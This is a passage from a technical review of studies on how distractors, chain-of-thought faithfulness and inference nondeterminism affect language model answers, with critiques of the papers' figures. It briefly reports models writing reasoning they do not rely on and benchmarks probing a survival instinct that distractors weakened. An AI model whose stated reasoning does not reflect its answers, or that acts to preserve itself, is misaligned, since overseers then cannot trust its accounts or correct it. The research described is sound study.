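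An experiment can show that attention causes errors only by changing the attention. Zhu and colleagues strengthened attention to relevant context and reduced distraction. But in the experiment on misspelled words, restoring the attention pattern while leaving the content damaged made three of the four models worse. Neither experiment covered the end of a long chain of reasoning, where the drift is supposed to do harm.

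### Changing the reasoning instead of the attention

It's also possible to leave attention alone and test directly whether a piece of reasoning affects the answer. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, inserted an error into one step of a chain of thought, such as "15 × 2 = 32", deleted all the steps after it, and measured how far the right answer's lead over its strongest competitor shrank:

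$$\text{drop} = 100 \cdot \frac{\text{lead}_{\text{clean}} - \text{lead}_{\text{corrupted}}}{|\text{lead}_{\text{clean}}|}$$

A lead that falls from 4 to 1 gives a drop of 75. On GSM8K, the average drop was above 96 for Llama-3.1-8B and a DeepSeek model for programming, so the correct reasoning accounted for nearly all of the right answer's lead. On PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles about made-up categories, Gemma-2-9B got 99% right, but its average drop was −52.5, meaning that the right answer's lead grew when the reasoning was wrong. A model can evidently write a chain of thought and not rely on it, even when it could attend to all of it.

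Ye and colleagues conclude that a step's influence peaks about 70% to 85% of the way through the chain, and that later steps add little or do harm, but their results vary more widely than that range. The peak came at step 5 or 6 of 8 on GSM8K, between steps 9 and 11 of 12 on a bracket-matching task, and anywhere from step 11 to the last step on PrOntoQA.

This result can't show whether early steps lose their influence as the text grows. The researchers deleted everything after the corrupted step, so it always stood right before the answer, whether it was the second step or the tenth. They also acknowledge that, because of the deletion, a small drop can mean either that the model didn't use the step or that the steps before it were already enough. Replacing the step and keeping the rest of the chain would better test the effect of distance from the answer.

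### Repeating key results

If attention to earlier conclusions weakens with distance, repeating them near the end should help. Lei and colleagues built their method, Insight Replay, on this idea:

1. The model reasons as usual and reaches an answer.
2. A separate prompt asks it to list the most important conclusions from that reasoning, without judging them.
3. A program reopens the reasoning and adds a passage that restates the question, lists the conclusions, gives the current answer and says that each point needs checking.
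4. The model continues from there and answers again.

They tried one and three rounds of this with six open models on four benchmarks of mathematics, science and programming, drawing 16 answers per problem. As a control, they also had the models double-check their reasoning without a list. The averages over the 24 combinations of model and benchmark were:

| Method | Gain in accuracy (points) | Tokens relative to ordinary reasoning |
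|---|---|---|
| Double-checking only | 0.61 | 1.12 |
| One replay | 0.90 | 1.14 |
| Three replays | 1.65 | 1.36 |

Three replays raised accuracy in all 24 combinations, though often by less than a point. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-32B was an outlier, rising from 25.8% to 35.0% on 62 programming problems. Without that result, the average gain would be about 1.3 points.

Lei and colleagues attribute more than 60% of the gain to the replay itself, by comparing three replays with a control that used plain double-checking. But three replays used much more text than the control. One replay is the fairer comparison because it used almost the same number of tokens as the control, and it scored only 0.29 points higher.

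Even that difference doesn't isolate the effect of attention. The added passage restates the question, breaks the solution into separate claims and tells the model to verify each one, and any of these could help a model with no attention problem. In the paper's worked example, Gemma-4-E4B had calculated 128 − 16 − 4 + 1 as 105 and answered 233. The replayed list repeated the wrong figure, but the model recalculated it as 109 and changed its answer to the correct 237. The model corrected an arithmetic mistake by checking it, rather than recovering an earlier conclusion it had lost access to.

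The paper also proves that replay raises the best accuracy a model can reach. The proof assumes that conclusions become less accessible with distance and that repeating them restores access, so it isn't evidence for either assumption. A stronger test would increase attention to the original conclusions without repeating them, as Xiang did with the instruction to write in French, and then measure accuracy.

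Lei and colleagues also used replay while training a 4-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many solutions and training favors the correct ones. With ordinary reasoning, average accuracy on AIME peaked at 27.9% and later fell to 21.6%. With replay, it peaked at 28.8% and stayed between 25% and 29% after the first 200 steps. They trained each version only once, so the late decline could be specific to that run.

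## Whether more reasoning helps when the input contains distractors

When Gemma-4-E4B checked its replayed conclusions, it found its own arithmetic mistake and corrected the answer. Extra reasoning could help against distractors in the same way, because a model that keeps checking may notice that a sentence is irrelevant to the question. But each extra step also gives the model another chance to use the irrelevant sentence in its answer.

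Both effects can occur at once. Suppose a model rechecks its answer several times. At each recheck, a distractor turns a right answer wrong with probability $u$, and the model corrects a wrong answer with probability $v$. If $e_k$ is the share of wrong answers after $k$ rechecks, then

$$e_{k+1} = (1-v)\,e_k + u\,(1-e_k)$$

The share of wrong answers moves towards $u/(u+v)$ wherever it starts. With $u = 0.02$ and $v = 0.08$, that limit is 20%, so five rechecks raise the share from 1% to 9% on an easy question and lower it from 60% to 44% on a hard one. Real probabilities surely vary with the question and the distractor, but the starting share matters when comparing experiments.

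### Eleven datasets with distractors added

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested seven reasoning models on NoisyBench, a set of 2,766 questions from 11 datasets:

- Three datasets (SealQA, MultihopRAG and Musique) have questions to answer from search results.
- Three test reasoning: AIME 2025, GPQA-Diamond and the logic problems of BBEH-Mini.
- Three test alignment. Two of these look for signs of self-awareness or a survival instinct, and BBQ tests for social bias.
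- Two, both from TauBench, have the model use tools to handle customer requests for a shop and an airline.

Each question came in four versions: alone, with 100 random documents, with 20 random chatbot conversations, or with hard negatives, which resemble the question but don't help to answer it. The search datasets already had hard negatives. For the other datasets, Gemini-2.5-Pro, one of the models tested, wrote them and checked that they neither changed the answer nor revealed it.

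| Model | No distractor | Random documents | Random chat | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 70.6 | 65.2 | 56.9 | 45.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.4 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 32.7 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

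Hard negatives did the most harm to every model, which agrees with the earlier finding that distractors are more harmful when they resemble the task.

The combined scores exaggerate the losses, though. Each is a harmonic mean (the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals), so a single score near zero lowers it a lot. The paper's headline drop of 80% is for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, whose score on the shop tasks fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The ordinary average of its 11 scores fell from 48.5 to 26.8, a drop of 45%. Gemini-2.5-Pro's ordinary average fell from 80.2 to 57.0, a drop of 29%, compared with 38% for its harmonic mean.

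The losses also differ between tasks. With hard negatives, Gemini-2.5-Pro's score dropped from 87.3 to 37.4 on Musique and from 74.8 to 25.2 on the shop tasks, but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on AIME and from 65.6 to 64.0 on SealQA.

Lee and colleagues write that random distractors are enough to cause misalignment, citing drops on BBQ from 94.0 to 60.5 for Gemini-2.5-Pro and from 93.0 to 33.7 for DeepSeek-R1. In their results table, however, both drops come from hard negatives. The two models scored 90.0 and 87.0 with random documents, and 84.0 and 85.0 with random conversations. Other results give the claim some support, since random conversations lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's score on the survival-instinct questions from 84.4 to 53.7.

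Lee and colleagues also turned the models into agents that could plan in several steps and call tools such as a search function and a calculator. This raised scores on clean questions, but with any of the three kinds of distractor, the agents did worse than the plain models. One likely reason, they suggest, is that a partial conclusion based on a distractor feeds into later steps.

### Longer reasoning as a symptom

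Lee and colleagues measured how similar each distractor was to its question and sorted the pairs into five groups by similarity. In the groups with greater similarity, the models wrote more reasoning and got fewer answers right. Longer distractors did not lead to longer outputs, so prompt length alone doesn't explain the extra reasoning.

The researchers call this an inverse scaling trend, in which more computation makes answers worse. But they did not control how long the models reasoned, so a confusing distractor could have made a model both write more and fail more often, without the extra writing causing the failures. The extra writing might even have prevented some errors.

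Their measure of uncertainty has a related problem. They added up to ten hard negatives per question and calculated the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$$

Entropy $H$ is 0.69 when two possible tokens each have a probability of 0.5, and 0.06 when one has 0.99 and the other 0.01. It rose steadily with the number of distractors, so the models became less certain of what to write. But part of the rise could come from length alone, because the final score uses the ten most uncertain tokens in each answer, and a longer answer has more chances to contain very uncertain ones.

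The attention analysis covered a single model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, on easy arithmetic questions with irrelevant numbers added. Strong attention to the distractor was much more common with wrong answers than with right ones. This attention may have caused the errors, but a model that has already started calculating with an irrelevant number will also attend to it.

### A reward for finding the useful text

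Lee and colleagues then tried to make three of the models more robust. They built a training set, NoisyInstruct, from questions, answers, distractors, and hints that contain useful information but not the answer.

Outcome-only reinforcement learning rewards a model when another model judges its final answer correct. A model that was misled during its reasoning can still earn this reward if it reaches the right answer by luck or from memory. The Rationale-Aware Reward (RARE) adds a second condition. The model must copy or paraphrase the useful information into a marked part of its reasoning, and the judge rewards it if that part matches the reference.

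The combined scores with hard negatives were:

| Method | Qwen3-4B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 24.6 | 6.3 | 41.6 |
| Prompting | 25.0 | 14.4 | 42.2 |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 16.7 | 14.7 | 27.5 |
| Outcome-only reward | 31.5 | 23.4 | 42.3 |
| Outcome reward and RARE | 33.4 | 25.6 | 44.4 |

Fine-tuning lowered the score in eight of the nine combinations of model and distractor type. Lee and colleagues blame catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities while learning new ones. (Training on distractors did help in GSM-DC, but that small model only had to learn one kind of problem.)

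RARE beat the outcome-only reward in all nine combinations, usually by about 2 points. The largest gain in the paper is partly due to a calculation error. For Qwen3-4B with random documents, the paper reports that the combined score rose 55%, from 35.7 without training to 55.5 with RARE. The combined score should be the harmonic mean of the 11 scores in that row, which is 44.6, so the gain is 25%. The two Qwen models' scores before training also differ from those in the main results. For Qwen3-4B with hard negatives, the score is 24.6 in this comparison and 32.7 in the main results. Differences that large make a 2-point gain hard to interpret.

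Still, the share of reasoning that followed a distractor fell steadily during training with RARE. This suggests that the content of the reasoning matters more than its length.

### Overthinking an easy question

The argument that longer reasoning itself does harm comes mainly from *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025). One of its questions is how many fruits a person has if they have an apple and an orange (described in the University of Edinburgh's *Why more thinking isn't always better*). In another question, about a cat and a dog, the added text gives a 46% probability that the cat weighs 325 grams and the dog 148 grams.

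Gema and colleagues found that Claude models became more distracted by irrelevant details the longer they reasoned. OpenAI's o-series models resisted the distractors but relied too much on how a problem was framed. With longer reasoning, models also moved from sensible assumptions to misleading correlations in the data, and all of them had trouble staying focused on complex deductions.

Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to produce the problem, so the tasks can't show how common it is. Counting two fruits also leaves almost no room for improvement, so further checking can do little except introduce errors, as in the calculation with 1% wrong answers at the start.

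### The same test with pictures

Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, ran similar tests on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that take images as well as text. They used photographs of an object to classify and geometry problems with a diagram. The distractors were extra objects, figures or writing in the image. For the geometry problems, the researchers also added irrelevant but plausible facts to the question.

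To compare long and short reasoning on the same question, the researchers sampled five answers to each question, ranked them by length and calculated the accuracy at each rank. Irrelevant sentences in the question made the reasoning longer and the answers worse, much as Gema and colleagues had found with text-only models. Distractors in the image also made the answers worse, but the reasoning stayed about the same length.

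Bae and colleagues conclude that whether the distractor is text or an image matters most. But they didn't put the same content into both forms. The geometry images contained handwritten mathematical expressions, while the text distractors were full sentences that read like part of the problem, which may have made models take longer to deal with them.

Ranking by length rules out the possibility that long answers are worse only because they belong to harder questions. It doesn't rule out that a run may be long because the model has already made a mistake and keeps writing to try to recover.

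Bae and colleagues also had another model list the features mentioned in each chain of thought and mark which belonged to the distractor. On the photographs, accuracy was above 97% when fewer than 20% of the features came from distractors, and near zero when more than half did. In one example, a ceramic musical instrument lies next to a fishing rod. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking rejected "fish" twice in its reasoning, returned to the idea that the question might be about fishing, considered "instrument" and ended with "fish".

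A second experiment kept the reasoning but blocked the final answer from attending to the distractor's features in it, and accuracy rose. Blocking attention to the correct object's features instead lowered accuracy. So a distractor does affect the answer once it has entered the reasoning. This is stronger evidence than the analysis in *Lost in the Noise*, which only measured attention.

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, asked whether training a model to reason makes it easier to distract. They added true but irrelevant information to 506 images, and people checked that the right answers stayed the same. They then compared reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from:

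| Model | Type | Accuracy without distractor (%) | Accuracy with distractor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Ordinary | 80.0 | 73.7 |
| MMR1 | Reasoning | 83.4 | 75.3 |
| MM-Eureka | Reasoning | 81.6 | 71.9 |
| OpenVLThinker | Reasoning | 82.2 | 69.4 |
| Vision-R1 | Reasoning | 77.1 | 66.0 |
| R1-OneVision | Reasoning | 71.9 | 61.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Ordinary | 84.8 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | Reasoning | 85.0 | 81.0 |

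All six reasoning models lost more accuracy than the model they came from when the input contained distractors. This pattern did not appear with blurred or noisy versions of the same images, so the reasoning models weren't more fragile in general. However, some of the differences amount to only about ten questions, and five of the six reasoning models came from the same model.

Wrong answers also mentioned the distractor more often than right ones. For GPT-5, 53% of wrong answers mentioned it, compared with 9% of right ones. Many right answers from other models also mentioned it (32% for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking), since a model may mention the distractor in order to dismiss it.

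### Dismissed, but not without effect

In the experiments with text so far, distractors made reasoning longer. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, found the opposite. They put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, labelled as old data, in front of 400 olympiad mathematics problems:

| Model | Accuracy, without → with the plays (%) | Reasoning tokens, without → with |
|---|---|---|
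| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 → 67.8 | 28,771 → 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 → 67.0 | 9,240 → 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 → 64.0 | 24,180 → 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8 → 80.3 | 23,090 → 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 → 70.8 | 29,615 → 23,380 |

The plays didn't seem to confuse the models. On easier problems, Qwen3-32B occasionally wrote that the text came from *Coriolanus* and had nothing to do with the mathematics, then continued with the problem. It reached its first candidate answer after 698 tokens with the plays, only slightly sooner than the 797 it took without them. Most of the reduction in length came after that answer, where the reasoning fell from about 2,600 tokens to 1,700, mainly because the model skipped checks.

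To confirm that the plays caused this, Rodionov and colleagues removed the last 64 tokens from nearly finished reasoning and had Qwen3-32B write them again. The model ended its reasoning within those tokens 21% of the time with no irrelevant text in the prompt and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of the plays, even though the reasoning up to that point was identical. It also rated its own confidence higher with the plays in the prompt. Results varied across other models. For Gemma 4 31B, the plays made almost no difference in this test, though earlier conversation turns did.

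Less reasoning doesn't always mean worse answers, either. The paper's largest reduction in reasoning, 74%, came when Gemini 3 Flash answered GPQA questions after an unrelated problem in the same conversation, and its accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. gpt-oss-120b reasoned 66% less when the plays were placed before the same questions, and its accuracy fell by 21 points.

If the missing checks caused the errors, then restoring them should help. Rodionov and colleagues tried this by adding a sentence that told the model to check everything again. They did it once with the plays still in the prompt and once with the plays removed, using the same reasoning as a starting point:

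| Condition | Gemma 4 31B (%) | Qwen3.5-27B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| With the plays, no extra check | 67.0 | 67.8 |
| Extra check, plays still there | 68.3 | 68.5 |
| Extra check, plays removed | 71.8 | 69.3 |
| Without the plays from the start | 72.7 | 74.5 |

This comes closest to a direct test of whether more reasoning helps, because the researchers made the models continue. With the plays still in the input, the extra check raised accuracy by about 1 point, or three to five problems out of 400, which may be due to chance. Removing the plays before the check helped more, especially for Gemma.

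Asking for maximum effort in the prompt raised accuracy for two models and lowered it for a third. With the plays included, Gemma's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 70.9% and Qwen's from 67.8% to 70.5%, although Qwen wrote slightly less than it did without the request. The request made gpt-oss-120b write 14% more, but its accuracy fell from 64.0% to 61.8%.

Training a model to keep reasoning despite irrelevant text didn't stop its accuracy from falling. Rodionov and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on examples that began with irrelevant text. Its reasoning then stayed nearly as long with 32,000 tokens of irrelevant text as without, but its accuracy on a set of school competition problems still fell from 96.1% to 93.8%. Before the training, it fell from 94.5% to 91.4%. With the same amount of earlier conversation instead, accuracy fell by 6.3 points after the training, slightly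 more than the 5.4 points before it. Shorter reasoning therefore explains at most part of the drop in accuracy.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement about length probably arises because the distractors differ in how separate they are from the question. A model can easily set aside Shakespeare labelled "old data", but it has to consider an extra angle in a geometry problem before rejecting it. Similarity in subject alone doesn't seem to lengthen reasoning. When Rodionov and colleagues replaced the plays with olympiad lemmas and proofs, Qwen3.5-27B and gpt-oss-120b still shortened their reasoning, and their accuracy was about the same as with the plays. In Bae and colleagues' experiment, the sentences that lengthened reasoning were part of the problem itself.

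Accuracy fell in both situations, so neither long nor short reasoning can explain every failure. A model may fail because it bases its reasoning on an irrelevant fact or because it stops before finding an ordinary mistake. More reasoning should help more with the second kind of failure, provided the model uses it to check the answer rather than return to the distractor.

The benefit of reasoning also depends on whether the model can identify the problem from the prompt. Made-up words are plainly irrelevant, and some reasoning effort reduced the instability they caused in GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.4 lost more accuracy on misspelled questions with high effort than with reasoning off, though the samples were small. Hard negatives are difficult because they look like material a careful solver should use. All the models in NoisyBench that have an effort setting ran at high effort, and hard negatives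 still lowered their scores by many points.

How much a model gains from more reasoning depends on the task. A model that can already count an apple and an orange gains nothing from another thousand tokens. On the olympiad problems, Rodionov and colleagues found that the plays hurt performance mostly on medium and hard problems, where the checks that the models skipped were more likely to matter. But difficulty doesn't reliably predict the harm from hard negatives, which hardly affected Gemini-2.5-Pro on AIME. One possible reason is that an AIME problem states everything the solver needs, so a model can ignore the rest of the prompt. Musique, by contrast, requires a model to pick facts out of several passages, and rereading those passages also means rereading the distractors.

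Models of similar ability reacted differently to the same text, as the Claude and o-series models did in Gema and colleagues' tests. On GPQA, adding the plays lowered gpt-oss-120b's score by 21 points but did not lower Gemini 3 Flash's. A developer would therefore have to test each model at several effort settings with the kind of irrelevant text it will receive in use. Where a program can identify that text, removing it before the model checks its answer seems more likely to help than asking for more reasoning with the text still there.

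## Why identical requests give different answers

A model can give two different answers to the same prompt with the same settings, even when the prompt contains no irrelevant text. Much of this variability comes from random sampling, which users can turn off in many models. Some remains even then, because the server's arithmetic doesn't always produce exactly the same result.

### Two nearly tied words

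Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, imagine a model that has to continue "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and". The word "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" has 0.499, so their logits differ by only 0.002. Leaving other words aside, the temperature changes their chances as follows:

| Temperature | "eggs" (%) | "butter" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.05 | 49.95 |
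| 0.5 | 50.1 | 49.9 |
| 0.1 | 50.5 | 49.5 |
| 0.01 | 55.0 | 45.0 |
| 0 (greedy decoding) | 100 | 0 |

A low temperature therefore makes a model give the same answer on repeated runs when one token has a clear lead, but not when two are almost tied. In the question about 9677, where "Yes" led "No" by 1, a temperature of 0.1 would have produced "Yes" in more than 99.99% of runs.

The jump at temperature zero happens because the formula would divide by zero there. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* that software switches to greedy decoding instead.

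Greedy decoding is very sensitive to small errors. Suppose a tiny change in the logits lowers the probability of "eggs" from 0.500 to 0.499 and raises that of "butter" from 0.499 to 0.500. This changes the word in about one run in a thousand at a temperature of 1, but in every run at a temperature of zero.

### What a seed settles

Sampling software takes its random numbers from a formula that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same series. For each token, the software takes the next number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose interval contains it. If "eggs" covers 0 to 0.500 and "butter" covers 0.500 to 0.999, a draw of 0.3 always gives "eggs".

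Sampled text is exactly repeatable if the seed and the probabilities stay the same. Hydari and Iqbal provide a script that loads two copies of GPT-2, a small older model, on an ordinary processor. Given the same seed, both copies should write the same text, even though the script samples every token.

Setting a seed doesn't keep the probabilities the same. If the probability of "eggs" falls to 0.499, a draw of 0.4995 gives "butter" instead. The model can change too. According to Joshi and colleagues, cloud providers may put a new version behind an old name without announcing it. OpenAI offers a seed setting and a "system fingerprint" that helps users notice such changes, but it promises only "mostly consistent" outputs. Hydari and Iqbal add that, for an agent, a web page or database entry can change between runs even when the seed is the same.

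Fixing the seed also doesn't make an answer correct. If a model answers "No" to the prime question in 27% of runs, about 27% of seeds will produce that wrong answer every time.

### Why the order of a sum matters

Rounding errors remain even when sampling is switched off. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, and language models often run in a 16-bit format called BF16, which keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. Between 1 and 2, the numbers BF16 can represent are 1/128, or about 0.0078, apart.

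Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16:

- If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which is closer to 1.0078 than to 1, so the result is 1.0078.
- If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, it gets 1.0016 and rounds this to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds to 1.

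In FP32, a 32-bit format with far smaller steps, both orders give the same result here, though other sums can still differ slightly. Attention scores and logits are sums of many terms, which gives the order plenty of chances to matter. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a program adds the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and gets 102 different results.

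### Other people's requests

A popular explanation for why the order of addition changes between two identical requests is that a graphics processor (GPU) has many cores working at once and adds up their results in whatever order they finish. Yuan and colleagues give roughly this explanation.

Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, disagrees. GPU programs can add results in the order they arrive, but the company says language models normally don't do this when computing logits. When its researchers multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit.

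The company blames batching instead. To save time, a server processes requests from several users together, and the size of this batch affects how it divides the work. With a large batch, each core can do a whole sum for one request. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and then add the partial results. In the example from Yuan and colleagues, the split could determine whether 0.0016 and 0.0027 are added together before they are added to the 1.

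Each way of dividing the work gives the same result every time, but different ways give slightly different results. The missing property is batch invariance, which means the result for one request doesn't depend on the other requests in the batch. If the server received exactly the same set of requests again, it would give the same answers. But users can't see or control the other requests, so the variation looks random to them. It can also occur on processors other than GPUs, since they too may divide the work differently for different batch sizes.

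To test this, Thinking Machines Lab had Qwen3-235B answer "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. The model produced 80 different answers. When the researchers switched to batch-invariant computation, all 1,000 answers were identical.

That is strong evidence about vLLM, the open-source program they used, but weaker evidence about commercial services, whose servers outsiders can't inspect. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) also supports this conclusion. Llama-3-8B gave varying answers through a hosted service but always gave identical answers when the researchers ran it on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimizations, so parallel cores alone evidently don't cause the variation.

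### How much precision matters

Batch size isn't the only thing that changes the order of a sum. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. They repeated this in three number formats: BF16, FP16 (also 16 bits, but with smaller steps) and FP32. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 combinations was as follows, in points:

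| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.6 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0 |

The abstract describes the largest figure as "up to 9% variation in accuracy", which understates the spread, because a standard deviation of 9.2 points across 12 results means the best and worst differ by at least 17 points. But these are differences between machines and settings, so they don't show how much variation a user would see on a single server. AIME is also a very small benchmark. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation in BF16 was only 1.0 point.

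In one of the paper's examples, two answers first differed at a token where the probabilities in one run were 49.75% for "know" and 43.91% for "have". In the other run, they were 46.64% for "know" and 46.65% for "have". The difference between the two words' logits was therefore 0.125 in the first run and almost zero in the second. Adjacent BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are exactly 0.125 apart, so if the logits were in that range, a single rounding step was enough to change the answer.

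Yuan and colleagues also tested sampling at a temperature of 0.7 and concluded that low precision makes average scores less stable there too, but their evidence is mixed. With 16 runs per AIME problem, the first model's average varied between set-ups by 1.7 points in BF16 and 1.2 in FP32. With 64 runs, it varied less in BF16 (0.4 points) than in FP32 (0.7). Rounding hardly matters in FP32, so most of this variation probably comes from sampling.

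### Which tokens are sensitive

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured token probabilities instead of comparing finished texts. They ran a question 50 times in a batch with other randomly chosen questions and compared the probabilities up to the point where any of the answers diverged. They tested four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on four kinds of GPU, all in BF16.

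About 90% of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01%, and only about 1% varied by as much as 5%. The variation was noticeable for tokens with a probability between about 0.2 and 0.8 (the abstract gives 0.1 to 0.9) and tiny for those near 0 or 1. The logits themselves varied by similar amounts everywhere, so the softmax must account for the difference. With two competing tokens, a small change $\varepsilon$ in the gap between their logits changes the probability $p$ by about

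$$\Delta p \approx p(1-p)\,\varepsilon$$

A change of 0.1 shifts a probability of 0.5 by 2.5 percentage points, a probability of 0.8 by 1.6 points, and a probability of 0.99 by only 0.1 points. Since this formula has no sharp cutoff, it doesn't matter much whether the range starts at 0.1 or 0.2.

Under greedy decoding, the sensitive range is much narrower, because a small change can flip the choice only when the top tokens are nearly tied. If one token has a probability of 0.8 and its only competitor has 0.2, their logits differ by 1.4, and a change of 0.1 can't reverse their order. When the model samples, a shift from 50% to 52.5% changes the word in about one run in 40, while sampling already makes two runs disagree at that token about half the time. Fu and colleagues nevertheless expect numerical variation to affect sampled text noticeably.

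The variation was similar across models, including four versions of Gemma 3 with 270 million to 12 billion parameters. If a model gives less stable answers than another, it is therefore probably because it has more near ties or writes longer answers, rather than because its rounding errors are larger. If so, a developer could estimate the risk of unstable answers from the probabilities in a single run.

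Fu and colleagues found more variation in larger batches when they compared runs on one GPU with different neighbors in the batch. Yuan and colleagues found more variation in smaller batches, but they compared different hardware set-ups at each batch size.

### From one token to another text

If the chance of a flip at each token is $q$, the chance that two runs have diverged after $n$ tokens is

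$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

If two runs have a 1 in 10,000 chance of diverging at each token, they diverge within 100 tokens 1% of the time, within 1,000 tokens 9.5% of the time, and within 10,000 tokens 63% of the time. A reasoning model can easily write 10,000 tokens, which helps to explain why the two reasoning models in the table above varied more than the others. The output of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B differed between at least two of the 12 set-ups on more than 90% of the MATH500 problems in BF16, but on only 2.2% in FP32.

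Runs are most likely to diverge where the top candidates for the next token are nearly tied. All 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "born on May 11, 1918, in". At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The texts split further at later near ties, and the most common version appeared only 78 times.

Both versions give the same birthplace for Feynman, so the difference in wording doesn't matter. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) defines two outputs as equivalent if they agree in every property that the next step uses. For a program written by a coding agent, those properties might be its tested behavior and interfaces, but not its variable names.

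A small difference in wording can also matter a lot. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of an agent that writes a database query. In one run, the query selects customers whose status is "active", and in another it selects those whose status is "active" or "pending". The queries differ by a few tokens but return different sets of customers.

### Measuring agreement

Atil and colleagues measured differences in wording separately from differences in answers. They asked each of five models every question ten times, with identical wording, temperature zero and a fixed seed. TARr@10 (total agreement rate for raw output) is the percentage of questions for which all ten output texts were identical, and TARa@10 is the percentage for which all ten final answers were the same.

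They used eight multiple-choice tasks and did not ask for a chain of thought. With a few solved examples in the prompt, the results included the following:

| Model and task | Same text ten times (%) | Same answer ten times (%) | Right at least once (%) | Right ten times (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, logical deduction | 36.8 | 99.6 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| GPT-4o, humorous name edits | 0.0 | 95.2 | 93.2 | 88.4 |
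| GPT-4o, college mathematics | 0.0 | 50.0 | 88.0 | 44.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, professional accounting | 76.6 | 91.1 | 52.5 | 48.9 |
| Llama-3-70B, professional accounting | 0.0 | 69.5 | 78.0 | 55.3 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, college mathematics | 0.0 | 7.0 | 75.0 | 3.0 |

When asked ten times to choose the funniest edit of a band or film name, GPT-4o never worded all ten responses identically, but it nearly always chose the same option. On half of the college mathematics questions, the answer itself changed between runs.

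The widely quoted gap of about 70 points comes from the last row, where Mixtral was right at least once in ten runs on 75% of the questions and right every time on 3%. This gap compares the best of ten answers to each question with the worst of ten, and no two whole runs differed by that much. A model that guessed among four options would be right at least once in ten runs on 94% of the questions. Mixtral may have been close to guessing, since its median accuracy on this task was 31.5%. On some tasks, the accuracy of whole runs differed by 5 to 15 points, which is still a lot for a setting that should produce no difference.

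Models that wrote longer answers gave less consistent answers across repeated runs, as expected from the 1-in-10,000 calculation. But longer answers also tended to be less accurate, so harder questions may explain part of this pattern. The program that extracted the answers used many fixed rules and may have misread some unusually worded answers. The models date from 2024 or earlier.

Short answers can be quite stable even with sampling on. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2025), models answered each multiple-choice question ten times in at most three tokens, enough to give the letter of an option. At a temperature of 0.3, Llama-3.3-70B gave the same letter at least nine times out of ten on 98% of the questions. Atil and colleagues found far less agreement for Llama-3-70B at temperature zero, from 25% to 82% across four sets of exam questions. The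 models and questions differ, but answer length seems to have mattered more than temperature.

### Making a server repeat itself

FP32 makes rounding errors much smaller, but it needs about twice as much memory and time as BF16. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose LayerCast, which stores the model's weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 just before each calculation. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of the texts diverged.

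Batch-invariant computation keeps the rounding errors but makes them the same every time. Thinking Machines Lab did this for the three kinds of operation in which a transformer adds up many numbers:

- To normalize a vector, one core always does the whole sum, even if other cores are idle.
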